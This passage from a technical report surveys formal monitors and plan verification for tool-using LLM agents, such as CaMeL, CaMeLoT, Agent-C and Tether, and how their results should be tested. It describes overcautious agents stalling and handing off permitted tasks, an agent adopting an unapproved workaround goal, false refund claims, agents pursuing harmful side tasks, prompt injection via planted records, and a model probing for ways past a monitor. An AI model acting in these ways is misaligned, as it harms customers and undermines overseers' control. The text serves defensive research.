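| With the monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification alone prevented only three violations for each model. With sub-plans, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed verification, but its agent still broke rules 12 times, so most of the violations probably occurred when the agent departed from its plan. The monitor eliminated the violations and produced the largest rise in success. No configuration used the monitor without a plan, so it's unclear from the table how much of that rise depends on the plan. Reddy and colleagues' four gates, which don't use a plan, raised an older model's success on airline tasks by about 12 points.

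The best evidence for the plan comes from the retail tasks with Opus. Without a guardrail, Opus often collected all the necessary information and then hesitated. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one and handed 23 tasks to a human. With *Soteria*, it made the change every time. A plan that names the next step can help an overcautious agent act, which blocking calls can't do. However, He and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort, and a model with more time to think might hesitate less.

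Planning raises the cost of conversations because *Soteria* writes a new plan every time the customer replies. With Opus, the average cost of an airline task rose from $0.32 without a guardrail to $0.80 with *Soteria*. With GPT-5.4-mini, it rose from $0.03 to $0.125. On Toolathlon, where each request needs only one plan, the cost with Opus fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

On Toolathlon, the agents also completed fewer tasks with *Soteria*. Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail, counting runs that broke rules, and 18.6% with *Soteria*. Haiku fell from 16.3% to 9.3%. He and colleagues conclude that safety and utility need not conflict, which fits their airline and retail results better than their Toolathlon results.

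### CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner

Verifying a plan is most useful if the agent then follows it exactly. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses a program to execute the plan, so the model cannot deviate from it.

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads emails, websites or other outside text. When the plan needs something from that text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it and returns a value. An attacker who hides instructions in an email can therefore change the returned value, but can't add steps to the plan.

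A false value can still do harm, for instance if it names the recipient of a payment. CaMeL's interpreter, the program that runs the plan, therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL's policies. They check one call at a time, so they can't naturally express that an agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. They also run only when the plan reaches the call. If a security agent needs approval to disconnect a computer from the network but its plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the omission only after the agent has finished a long investigation.

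### From a plan to a model checker

CaMeLoT adds a check between planning and execution:

1. A program parses the Python plan into tool calls, assignments, branches and loops.
2. It turns these into a finite-state model, in which states are points in the plan and transitions are possible next steps.
3. It labels the states with facts such as which tool runs there, which tools have already run, and whether an argument comes from an untrusted source.
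4. nuXmv, a model checker, examines every path through the model for violations of the rules.
5. If it finds one, it returns the path as a counterexample. The software describes the path in English and asks the privileged model for a corrected plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

The rules use computation tree logic, a temporal logic for branching futures. AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The ticket rule for the security agent reads:

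AG(create_ticket ⇒ AF(resolve_ticket ∨ escalate_ticket))

A plan that creates a ticket and then ends without doing either breaks the rule, and the model checker finds this before the ticket is created. CaMeL may still stop an approved plan partway because of something learned only at run time, which would leave the ticket open.

Repair works as follows in one of their examples. The user wants to send Bob a message about a meeting. The plan reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and sends the message to that address. Anyone who can write in the channel could plant a false address. CaMeLoT labels the address as untrusted, and the plan breaks the rule

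AG(send_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

In the counterexample, the agent would read the channel and then send a message to an untrusted recipient. A good repair might take Bob's address from the user's request, if it is there. If it isn't, and no trusted tool can supply it, further attempts to repair the plan won't help.

### False alarms and missed violations

The finite-state model leaves out the conditions of branches and loops, so it allows both outcomes at each branch and any number of iterations of each loop. It therefore contains every path the real plan could take, along with some it couldn't.

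This causes false alarms. Suppose a plan asks each manager on a list for approval and then disconnects the computer. The list always has at least one name, but the model includes a path where the loop runs zero times and nobody approves anything, so CaMeLoT rejects a safe plan. The same can happen to an airline plan that runs the flown-status check inside "if the customer wants to cancel" and cancels inside a second, identical "if". The model treats the two conditions as independent, so it includes a path that skips only the check.

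Uncertainty about where data came from also causes false alarms. A calendar event's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the author is usually unknown at planning time, so CaMeLoT labels the description as untrusted.

Leaving out conditions and values also hides errors. The labels record that a tool has run, but not for which reservation or with what result. An airline plan could check RES456 and then cancel RES123, or cancel a reservation after its check returned "false", and still satisfy a rule that a check must come before a cancellation. *Soteria*'s verifier detects both errors because its logs contain arguments and results. CaMeLoT, however, can handle plans with loops.

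### How CaMeLoT performed

Nikolaou and colleagues first translated CaMeL's own security policies for AgentDojo's tools and could fully express 22 of the 28. Most of the other six depend on facts that exist only at run time.

CaMeL and CaMeLoT then both ran on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. On 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. On the other 75, they agreed in 59 cases, allowing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeLoT alone blocked 7 plans, and CaMeL alone blocked 9.

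CaMeLoT thus blocked 24 of 97 legitimate requests. Repairing the plans might have let some of them through, but the researchers had turned repair off for this test, except to replace Python code that CaMeLoT can't process. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a counterexample leads to a good plan. The researchers also plausibly argue that rejecting bad plans early saves tokens and tool calls, but they report no figures for this.

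Another test used the security agent and seven rules, each with a handmade plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT also caught four faulty plans that Haiku wrote after prompts such as an instruction to skip the approval because time was short.

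CaMeLoT's most novel feature is that it can have a model derive rules for a single task from the request, such as "the plan must send a message". The model fills in one of ten fixed forms, and ordinary code translates it into logic. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the model identified exactly which state-changing actions were required. In most of the remaining cases, the derived rule would be wrong and could reject a good plan or accept an incomplete one.

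The fixed forms matter mainly for weak models. When models wrote the formulas directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced 182 valid ones out of 655 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 551 out of 554, though a valid formula can still misstate the request.

### When to verify a plan

Verifying a plan is most useful when a task has many steps, the early ones are hard to undo, and the agent knows most of what it needs at the start. An agent talking with an airline customer often lacks that knowledge, because the customer may mention a second reservation or a tight budget only halfway through, which can make the plan obsolete.

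For routine procedures, the airline may not need a model to write the plan. Cancellations follow the same steps every time, so a developer can write and verify the procedure once, leaving the agent only to choose it and fill in the reservation number. *Soteria*'s library of sub-plans is a step in this direction, and He and colleagues suggest storing and reusing whole plans to reduce costs. The more an airline handles this way, the more its agent resembles ordinary booking software with a language model as the front end. That probably works well for cancellations but poorly for requests that nobody anticipated.

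## Testing a constrained agent and reading the figures

The airline needs to know whether the agent follows its policy and still serves customers, regardless of how a developer applies the rules. Published test results are easy to misread, partly because papers use the same word for different measures.

### Three measures with overlapping names

Conformance is the share of runs that break no encoded rule. Task completion is the share that finish the task, with or without a violation, and compliant success is the share that finish it without one. Kamath et al. call compliant success "utility", while He et al. use "utility" for task completion and call compliant success the "success rate". On airline tasks without a guardrail, Kamath et al. report a utility of 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and He et al. report a utility of 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sonnet's 42% is compliant success, for which the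 Opus figure is 52%.

A single row from He and colleagues shows how the measures relate. GPT-5.4-mini, with no guardrail, attempted 50 airline tasks. Its task completion was 48%, its compliant success 34% and its conformance 64%, which gives these counts:

| | No rule broken | At least one rule broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Task not completed | 15 | 11 | 26 |
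| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Neither figure alone is enough to judge the agent, because the completion figure includes seven tasks that it finished by breaking a rule, and the conformance figure includes 15 runs in which the customer didn't get what they came for.

Compliant success can't be calculated from the other two. If u is task completion and c is conformance, compliant success s can lie anywhere in the range

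max(0, u + c − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(u, c)

If a paper reports only completion and conformance, the agent here could have properly served anywhere from 6 to 24 customers (12% to 48%). Reporting only compliant success is no better, because the other 33 runs could be harmless failures or serious violations.

The choice of measure can also change which system looks better. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec and *Soteria* both completed 60% of the airline tasks, but with AgentSpec only 50% were compliant. On the 43 Toolathlon tasks, AgentSpec's conformance with the same model was 93%, but the agent completed only one task and broke a rule in doing so.

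The 18 non-compliant runs in the table contained 29 violations. The number of violations depends on how the developer divided the policy into formulas. For example, an agent that cancels a reservation without looking it up breaks three of the 24 airline rules at once, because each requires the lookup. The share of runs with a violation depends less on how the policy is divided.

### What 100% conformance confirms

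When the monitor and the evaluation use the same rules φ, conformance should be 100% whatever those rules are. A lower figure would indicate a fault in the software, such as a tool call that bypassed the monitor. The test is worth running to find such faults, but it can't detect wrong or missing rules.

For example, the airline rules by He and colleagues don't stop an agent from upgrading a reservation to business class to make it cancellable, although the researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Suppose the agent upgrades the reservation, looks it up again, checks the flown status and then cancels. The second lookup returns "business", which makes the reservation eligible for cancellation, and the rules allow the upgrade, so the workaround would count as fully conformant.

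The list also has no formula for the customer's explicit confirmation, so an agent that cancels an eligible trip without asking the customer could score 100%. Kamath and colleagues do encode the confirmation, so the conformance figures in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

### What an independent test needs

An independent test needs a second set of rules, written from the policy document by someone who hasn't seen the monitor's rules. If the two sets give different verdicts on a run, at least one of them is wrong or the policy is ambiguous. Yu and colleagues' separately encoded policy, for example, exposed violations that their compiled rules had allowed.

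The test should also compare the final database with the expected one. This catches wrong amounts and changes that bypassed the monitor, but it misses violations that don't affect the final data, such as skipping the flown-status check on a trip that happened not to have been flown.

People then need to read a sample of the runs. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs labelled as safe or unsafe, offers a workable model in which two reviewers judge each run independently and a third settles disagreements. The reviewers changed the automatic safe-or-unsafe label for only five runs, but they corrected details such as what had gone wrong or what harm it caused in 129 of the runs that remained unsafe. Automatic labels may therefore be good enough for counting violations but not for deciding which rule to repair.

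An airline with many runs could have people review every run where the two rule sets or the database check disagree, plus a random sample of the runs that passed everything. The sample matters because both rule sets may omit the same clause.

A developer who repairs rules while auditing the results, as He and colleagues did, should also run the final test on tasks they did not use for the repair.

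### What small samples allow

Agent-C prevented harm in all 17 adversarial tasks in each domain. If the true rate of harm on such tasks is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the data are compatible with every p for which this chance is at least 5%. The upper limit for 17 tasks is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

So a system that causes harm in up to about 16% of such tasks could still pass this test. The limit falls slowly as the number of tasks grows:

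| Independent tasks, none with harm | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An airline that wants to rule out a premature cancellation rate of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 tests with no premature cancellations. Kamath and colleagues ran each of 17 tasks three times, but those 51 runs are not equivalent to 51 independent tasks. Repeated runs often end the same way when the agent's temperature is zero, and they don't test the agent against attacks that nobody wrote into the tasks.

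Even the contrast with the unguarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did harm in 5 of the 17 retail tasks, is weaker evidence than it looks. If Agent-C had no effect and each of the five changes in outcome was equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. Agent-C's proof is stronger support because it doesn't depend on the number of tasks, though it covers only the encoded rules.

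Success rates on ordinary tasks are also imprecise when the test set is small. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Running two systems on the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually narrows the margin of error for the difference between them.

Results can also vary between runs of the same test. In He and colleagues' five runs of the airline test, the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini's compliant success averaged 35.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, even though the temperature was zero. Their confidence intervals cover this variation but not the uncertainty about how the agent would do on a different set of 50 tasks.

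### Formal monitoring of recorded attacks

Replaying old runs produces a large sample with fewer resources. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, using recordings that come with existing safety benchmarks rather than running an agent. They converted the recorded tool calls into events and passed them to MonPoly, an established monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits.

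They used five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one class of risky action: destroying data, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing devices or settings. The rule for destructive actions is

∀a. G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))

A program assigned tools to these classes by keywords in their names, such as "delete" or "cancel". The table shows how often at least one rule fired. The AgentDojo runs are from GPT-4o. STAC consists of attacks in which a chain of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful one. R-Judge contains safe and unsafe records.

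| Recordings | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | No harmless runs available |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The false-alarm rate is 29.3%, with a wide 95% interval (22.0–37.8%) because there were only 123 harmless runs. This rate is too high for a monitor that blocks calls. Suppose 10 of an airline's 10,000 monthly sessions contain a successful attack. At these rates the rules would flag 7 of the 10, along with about 2,900 harmless sessions. We can learn little from the STAC figure alone, because a rule that flags everything would score 100% on STAC.

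Two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC attacks as MonPoly and the researchers' own program. This agreement is good evidence that the software evaluates the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas themselves are good, as the false alarms on AgentDojo show.

The keywords caused some errors too. In the first version, the keyword meant to detect acknowledgements, "ack", matched unrelated Slack tools. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered false alarms from 31.7% to 29.3%. Across four assignments of tools to classes, the false-alarm rate ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

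The main cause of the false alarms, however, is that the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user can never approve a proposed action. A rule that blocks a transfer unless someone approved it therefore blocks every transfer. In STAC, the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 attacks. None of the three benchmarks records real times, so they cannot be used to test a rule such as "the consent must be less than 24 hours old".

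For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the policy requires confirmation. In 52.5% of them, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. A benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would allow a much better test.

When the recordings contain useful history, a more specific rule helps. In the banking tasks, the general rule on payments flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. A more specific rule, which flags a transfer only if the payee hasn't appeared in earlier account data, flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of only 25 runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In runs pooled from many models, the general rule alone flagged 75 harmless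 banking runs, and the specific rule alone flagged none. The researchers report a very small p-value for this difference, but the specific rule can only flag a subset of what the general rule flags, so the direction was certain in advance.

Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. A false alarm might only lead to one extra question to the customer, or it might make the whole task fail. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough to intervene, but it is unknown whether the agent would then have found another way to carry out the attack.

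Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for each event. These include the tool, the action, its target, the time, the ID of any approval, the session, the state before and after the call, and how far the source of the data can be trusted. An airline can log the same fields in its own tests.

### Errors in the airline and retail benchmarks

Even a careful test gives misleading results if the answer key is wrong. The *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks on Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, reports known problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 tasks. Princeton HAL also offers a cleaned version with the other 26. Some of the answer keys for the excluded tasks require the agent to cancel flights against the policy, or to issue compensation when the conditions for it aren't met.

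On such a task, an unguarded agent that makes the forbidden cancellation gets credit for task completion, while a guarded agent that correctly refuses gets none. Neither can achieve compliant success. Kamath and colleagues used the 50 original airline tasks, and their best compliant success was 43.5%. If all 24 faulty tasks were impossible to complete compliantly, the ceiling would be 52%. The real ceiling is probably higher, since an agent can sometimes guess the intended outcome of an ambiguous task, but some of the failures may well be due to errors in the benchmark.

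Faulty reference solutions also distort any count of wrongly blocked calls that relies on them, such as Reddy and colleagues'. If a reference solution itself breaks the policy, a correct block can be counted as wrong.

*SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline domain and missing details in retail, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several. The project released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Sierra, which maintains *τ²-Bench*, audited that benchmark's simulated customers and found problems such as conversations that ended too early. Sierra later released further corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Results are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of the tasks.

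The simulated customer also has to stay the same. Kamath and colleagues used one model for the customer throughout, but He and colleagues used the same model for the agent and the customer, so their comparison of Haiku with Opus changes both. Their comparison of guardrails for a given model keeps the customer model the same.

### A test procedure

Before the first run, the developer should fix the monitor's rules, obtain the independent set, check the answer keys against the policy and choose one model to play the customer. The same tasks then go through these steps, each with several repetitions:

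1. **Unconstrained baseline.** The agent has its tools and the policy in its prompt, but nothing blocks its calls. A checker records violations without intervening. If violations are rare here, the monitor has little room to improve compliant success.
2. **Monitor only.** The monitor refuses forbidden calls and returns only "denied". A message that explains the refusal is already a form of guidance, so it belongs in a separate run.
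3. **Guidance only.** The agent gets the verified plan or list of remaining steps, with no monitor. This measures how much of the improvement comes from telling the agent what to do.
4. **Both together.** Subtracting the result of step 2 gives the value of guidance for an agent that already has a monitor. The published ablation of *Soteria* lacks this comparison.
5. **Changed rules.** The developer alters the policy, for example by shortening the 24-hour cancellation window to 12 hours, and updates the prompt, the formulas and the answer keys. An agent that has learned the familiar policy may keep proposing cancellations at 20 hours. The developer can also delete one formula on purpose to see whether the independent rules catch the resulting violations.
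6. **Adversarial inputs.** Simulated customers lie about their bookings, claim approvals they never gave or ask for other people's reservations, and tool results contain planted instructions. The attacker should be able to adapt after a refusal. This step can separate rules that look equally good in ordinary use: Kekatos and colleagues tested two versions of the payee rule that gave identical results until someone tampered with the records.

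At every step, the developer records all three measures, along with wrongly blocked calls, transfers to a human, cost and delay. Cost per task can mislead when success rates differ, so it helps to divide it by the rate of compliant success. In tests by He and colleagues with Opus, a retail task cost $0.37 without a guardrail and $0.64 with *Soteria*, but each compliant success cost about $0.80 without a guardrail and $0.71 with *Soteria*. On the airline tasks, *Soteria* also cost more per compliant success, at about $0.90 against $0.61 without a guardrail.

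The developer should record the slowest delays as well as the median. With GPT-5.4-mini, *Soteria*'s planner took about half a second in the median turn of an airline conversation, but nearly 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. A customer who might not notice half a second could mistake the longer wait for a broken chat.

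## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, whereas testing can find failures only in the cases someone tries. Even when the rules are right, a developer who relies on a proof needs to know how each assumption can fail.

### Endings that the agent cannot bring about

Agent-C, the monitor by Kamath and colleagues, accepts a tool call as long as a compliant ending is logically possible. Its solver can assume whatever answers from people and tools would make such an ending possible, but the agent controls only its own calls.

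Suppose a security agent may isolate a computer, or host, from the company network. It must later restore every host it isolates, and it needs an approval before restoring one:

After(isolate(host = h₁), True, restore(host = h₂), h₁ = h₂)

Before(restore(host = h₁), True, approve(host = h₂), h₁ = h₂ ∧ output = "granted")

The tool *approve* sends a request to a duty manager, who answers "granted" or "refused". The agent first isolates host H7. Agent-C allows this because the manager could grant approval and the agent could then restore the host. The agent calls *approve*, but the manager permanently refuses because H7 is still infected. Restoring H7 would now break the second rule, and leaving it isolated would break the first. The formula is still satisfiable because no rule makes a refusal final, so the failure appears only when the session ends in an error with H7 offline.

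Supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s for factories and other systems that move in discrete steps, supplies the missing distinction. A controllable event is one that a supervisor can prevent, such as the call to isolate H7. An uncontrollable event is one that it can't prevent, such as the manager's refusal, a tool error or a customer hanging up. Let L be the set of traces that can occur, finished or not, and K the set that the supervisor wants to allow. K is controllable if

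for every t in K and every uncontrollable event u: if tu is in L, then tu is in K.

The permitted set K is controllable if no event that the supervisor can't prevent leads out of it. In the example, K should contain only traces that can still end compliantly. The trace "isolate H7" belongs in K, but a refusal, which the supervisor can't prevent, turns it into "isolate H7, refused", which doesn't belong. K therefore isn't controllable. Shrinking K until it is controllable solves the problem, and here that removes every trace in which the agent isolates a host before it has the approval.

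Shielding applies similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and could do damage while exploring. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues treat a safety rule as a game between the agent and its environment. Software computes the states from which the agent can follow the rule no matter what the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep the agent in those states.

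The isolation rule also requires something to happen, so the agent must be able to force a compliant ending as well as avoid a bad step. For a session with a limited number of steps, let s be its state, a an action by the agent and o an outcome that the agent doesn't control:

Possible(s) = s is a compliant ending ∨ ∃a ∃o Possible(s after a and o)

Forceable(s) = s is a compliant ending ∨ ∃a ∀o Forceable(s after a and o)

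Agent-C's check resembles the first definition, and a shield for this rule would use the second.

| State of the session | Is a compliant ending possible? | Can the agent force one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done yet | Yes | Yes, by ending the session |
| Isolated, approval not yet requested | Yes | No |
| Isolated, approval refused for good | No | No |
| Approved, not isolated | Yes | Yes, by ending the session |
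| Isolated with approval already granted | Yes | Yes, by restoring the host |

A shield would therefore block the isolation until the agent has the approval. The table assumes the restoring tool always works and the manager can't withdraw an approval. If the designer allows for the tool failing permanently, the agent can't guarantee a compliant ending after any isolation, so the shield blocks isolation altogether. The designer has to decide which failures to plan for, and each one added can reduce what the agent is allowed to do.

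Waiting for approval also leaves an infected host on the network, which in a real attack is probably worse than restoring it late. It may be better to change the rule so that the agent always has a compliant option, such as "restore the host or hand the case to a human". The ticket rule in CaMeLoT, which accepts either resolving or escalating a ticket, has this form.

Plan verification already includes part of this reasoning. The verifier from He et al. requires every branch of a plan to comply, including the branch where *approve* returns "refused", so it would reject a plan that isolates first. A shield would work out the safe actions in every state, not just along one plan. This requires a model of everything the environment may do, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of hosts or reservations.

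### A wrong or outdated picture of the world

Before a cancellation, Agent-C reads the facts it needs from the tools' data, runs the solver, and then lets the tool act. Its guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the data between the read and the action. But a customer can board a plane in that time, and the solver alone may take up to two minutes. The agent's trace will still show no violation, and only a comparison with the airline's records will reveal that the customer boarded before the cancellation.

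Version numbers can close this gap. The flown-status check returns "unflown, version 17", the cancellation request includes the number 17, and the booking service cancels only if the reservation is still at version 17. The service must compare and cancel in one indivisible step. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, build a monitor that works this way. Each permission records the versions of the policy and data it depends on. The monitor reserves one exact action, compares the versions again when the action runs, and requires a new permission if either has changed.

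The service has to support version numbers, and frequent changes to a record force the agent to start again. Somebody must also decide which data to list as relevant. Harmless changes interrupt the agent if the list is too long, and outdated permissions get through if it is too short.

A robot can't check a version number to find out whether its surroundings have changed. Yidou-Weng and colleagues tested Meta-Ctrl on 100 household tasks from the Watch-And-Help benchmark, in which the planner receives a structured description of the simulated scene. All 100 of Meta-Ctrl's plans ran without an illegal action, but only 47 reached the goal. The same language model alone produced one plan that ran without an illegal action. When they ran 100 plans from another method, ProgPrompt, 91 failed at grabbing an object or putting it somewhere because a precondition was unmet, for example because a container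 was closed or the agent's hands were full.

The same errors can return on a real table, where the description comes from camera images. If the vision software misses that a door is closed, the automaton starts in the wrong state and permits an action the rule should forbid. A developer can make the robot look again before each risky step and treat an uncertain fact as unknown, but the robot will then be slower and stop more often.

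Tools can also break their contracts. *Soteria* aborts when a tool returns a value that its contract excludes, but a booking tool could return "cancelled" without cancelling anything, or cancel the customer's hotel as well. Looking the reservation up again takes one more call and reveals the first error. The developer would have to check everything the tool might have changed to find the second.

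A related problem occurs when the connection is lost. The tool may have acted even though no result came back, so a retry could repeat the action. Zhu and Wang give each request a unique key. An exact repeat gets the stored receipt instead of triggering the action again, and the monitor refuses a different request with the same key.

### One tool with many effects

Rules on tool calls work well if a call's name and arguments reveal what it does. That is roughly true of "cancel RES123". It isn't true of a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent writes. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, illustrate the problem with three commands:

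1. Upload the file report.txt to GitHub's server.
2. Copy servers.csv, a confidential inventory, over report.txt.
3. Upload report.txt again.

The first and third commands are identical, but only the third leaks the inventory.

Sistla and colleagues work out how a developer could write a rule against this in Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar with temporal logic. If the agent has typed tools (separate tools for copying, writing and uploading, each with named arguments), the rule can forbid uploading any file that the agent copied from servers.csv and hasn't overwritten since. If the agent has a generic shell instead, every event is a single string. Dogwood can match a past command only by its exact text or by a wildcard for the whole field, so the developer has to put the exact copying command in the rule, which then doesn't cover other commands that copy the file.

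Typed tools don't solve the whole problem. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, the rule needs a second pattern. With m tools that can copy data, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns, which is already 120 for three tools and four copies. A broader rule could forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It would catch chains of any length but would also block a harmless report copied from a public template. Dogwood also looks back only 24 hours by default.

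Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues, attaches a sensitivity label to each file instead of searching a log. For every command, it does the following:

1. It runs the command in a disposable layer over the file system, while a proxy holds back outgoing network requests.
2. It records the system calls, which are the command's requests to the operating system to open, read or write something.
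3. It translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload".
4. It checks these actions against the policy and updates the labels.
5. It releases a held request only if the policy allows everything up to that point, and discards the file changes if the policy forbids an action.

The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. A copy gets the higher of two labels, that of the source file and that of the destination folder:

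label(copy) = max(label(source), label(folder))

Copying the inventory therefore makes the report Sensitive. In the simplified example, a rule that allows only Public files to leave still blocks the second upload after any number of copies. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even when their contents are unrelated. This reduces the risk of missing a leak but causes some false alarms.

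Sistla and colleagues used Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove seven properties of their test policy for traces of any length, including that Secret data stays on the local network. The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover whether system calls are translated into those actions correctly. To look for gaps in the translation, the researchers generated random file operations and had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get around the monitor in 10 tasks. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time at first. One gap was that the translation missed hard links, which are additional names for the same file. Two rounds of repairs reduced the success rate to zero.

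The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs, the agent pursued a harmful side task. The baseline was Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
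| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether can trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether new code in a permitted file is malicious. They also left out runs with background processes or database queries. A stricter policy can block all of these runs, but it would also block legitimate database work.

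The false-alarm rate is probably optimistic as well, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested changes to protected files, where asking the user would be reasonable. Another 17 came from reads of confidential files, for example by commands that search every file on the computer.

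Tether wouldn't enforce the flown-status rule for an airline agent that uses a shell, because its abstract actions record which server a request goes to but not whether the request looks up a reservation or cancels it. The airline would do better to give the agent typed booking tools and no shell, though the agent then can't improvise and a developer has to build a tool for every job.

### Records that untrusted content can influence

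A policy that depends on past events is only as reliable as the record of those events. Suppose a monitor allows payments only to recipients that appear in earlier account data. If it accepts anything that looks like an account record, someone who can write text that the agent will read may be able to make a stranger look like a known recipient. This can work even if the language model isn't fooled, because the monitor itself relies on the false entry.

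Kekatos and colleagues tested this weakness on the AgentDojo recordings. False records made the monitor accept 94% of the banking runs and 99% of the office runs that their rules on payees and email recipients had flagged. They then changed the rules to accept a value only if it came in response to a lookup the agent had issued. None of the false records worked after this change, and the rules flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before.

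This defence depends on the monitor receiving results directly from the tool software, together with the identity of the call that produced them. It doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool or can forge the lookup. Kekatos and colleagues suggest further conditions, such as tying an approval to the exact recipient and amount, and requiring that a trusted contact existed before the session began. They couldn't test these because the recordings lack the necessary fields.

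The agent's own entries, such as its record of the customer's consent in Agent-C, need the same care. A button press in the chat window, recorded directly in the monitor's log, would be better evidence, but the customer would have to press a button for every change.

Records also need protection after they are written. Zhu and Wang link each receipt to the previous one with a hash, a short digest that changes whenever the content does. A separate program then reconstructs the run from the receipts. In their tests, it rejected all 2,692 altered versions, including 1,631 in which the researchers had recalculated the hashes to match. Such a chain exposes later tampering, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written.

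### Replies that no rule checks

When the model writes text instead of a tool call, Agent-C checks only whether the trace may end there. An airline's agent could tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having called the refund tool, and the trace would not break any rule. The airline may learn of this only from a complaint or by comparing transcripts with traces.

Rules on tool calls can prevent some harmful replies. Kamath and colleagues describe a retail session in which the agent, guarded by DynaGuard, looked up an order before identifying the customer and then disclosed the details. Agent-C would have blocked the lookup, so the model would have had no details to disclose. This approach protects data that the agent must not read at all, but it does not prevent false promises, which the agent can make without reading any data.

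When a statement has consequences, the developer can have the agent make it through a tool call. For example, a tool called *confirm_refund* could take a reservation number, and ordinary software could write the message using the amount from the refund record. The monitor can then require that a refund has succeeded before the call. This works only if the agent cannot make the same statement in free text, and it makes the conversation stiffer.

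Labels like Tether's could also cover replies. Tether raises the label of the agent's working memory when the agent reads sensitive material, and a developer could treat a message to the customer as data leaving the system. But then, as with FORGE's information-flow rules, reading a single confidential note would block even a harmless greeting.

Rules about the structure of a trace can't assess the meaning of its content. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the STAC attack chains in categories that depend on content, such as harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result. Some judgement of meaning is therefore hard to avoid. A second language model can judge what a reply means, but without a formal guarantee.

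### Goals that the agent adds after approval

A long-running agent revises its plan as it works. In the business-class workaround, for example, the airline's agent adopts a new goal of making a ticket cancellable. Nobody approved that goal, but every call the agent makes to reach it may be on the list of permitted actions.

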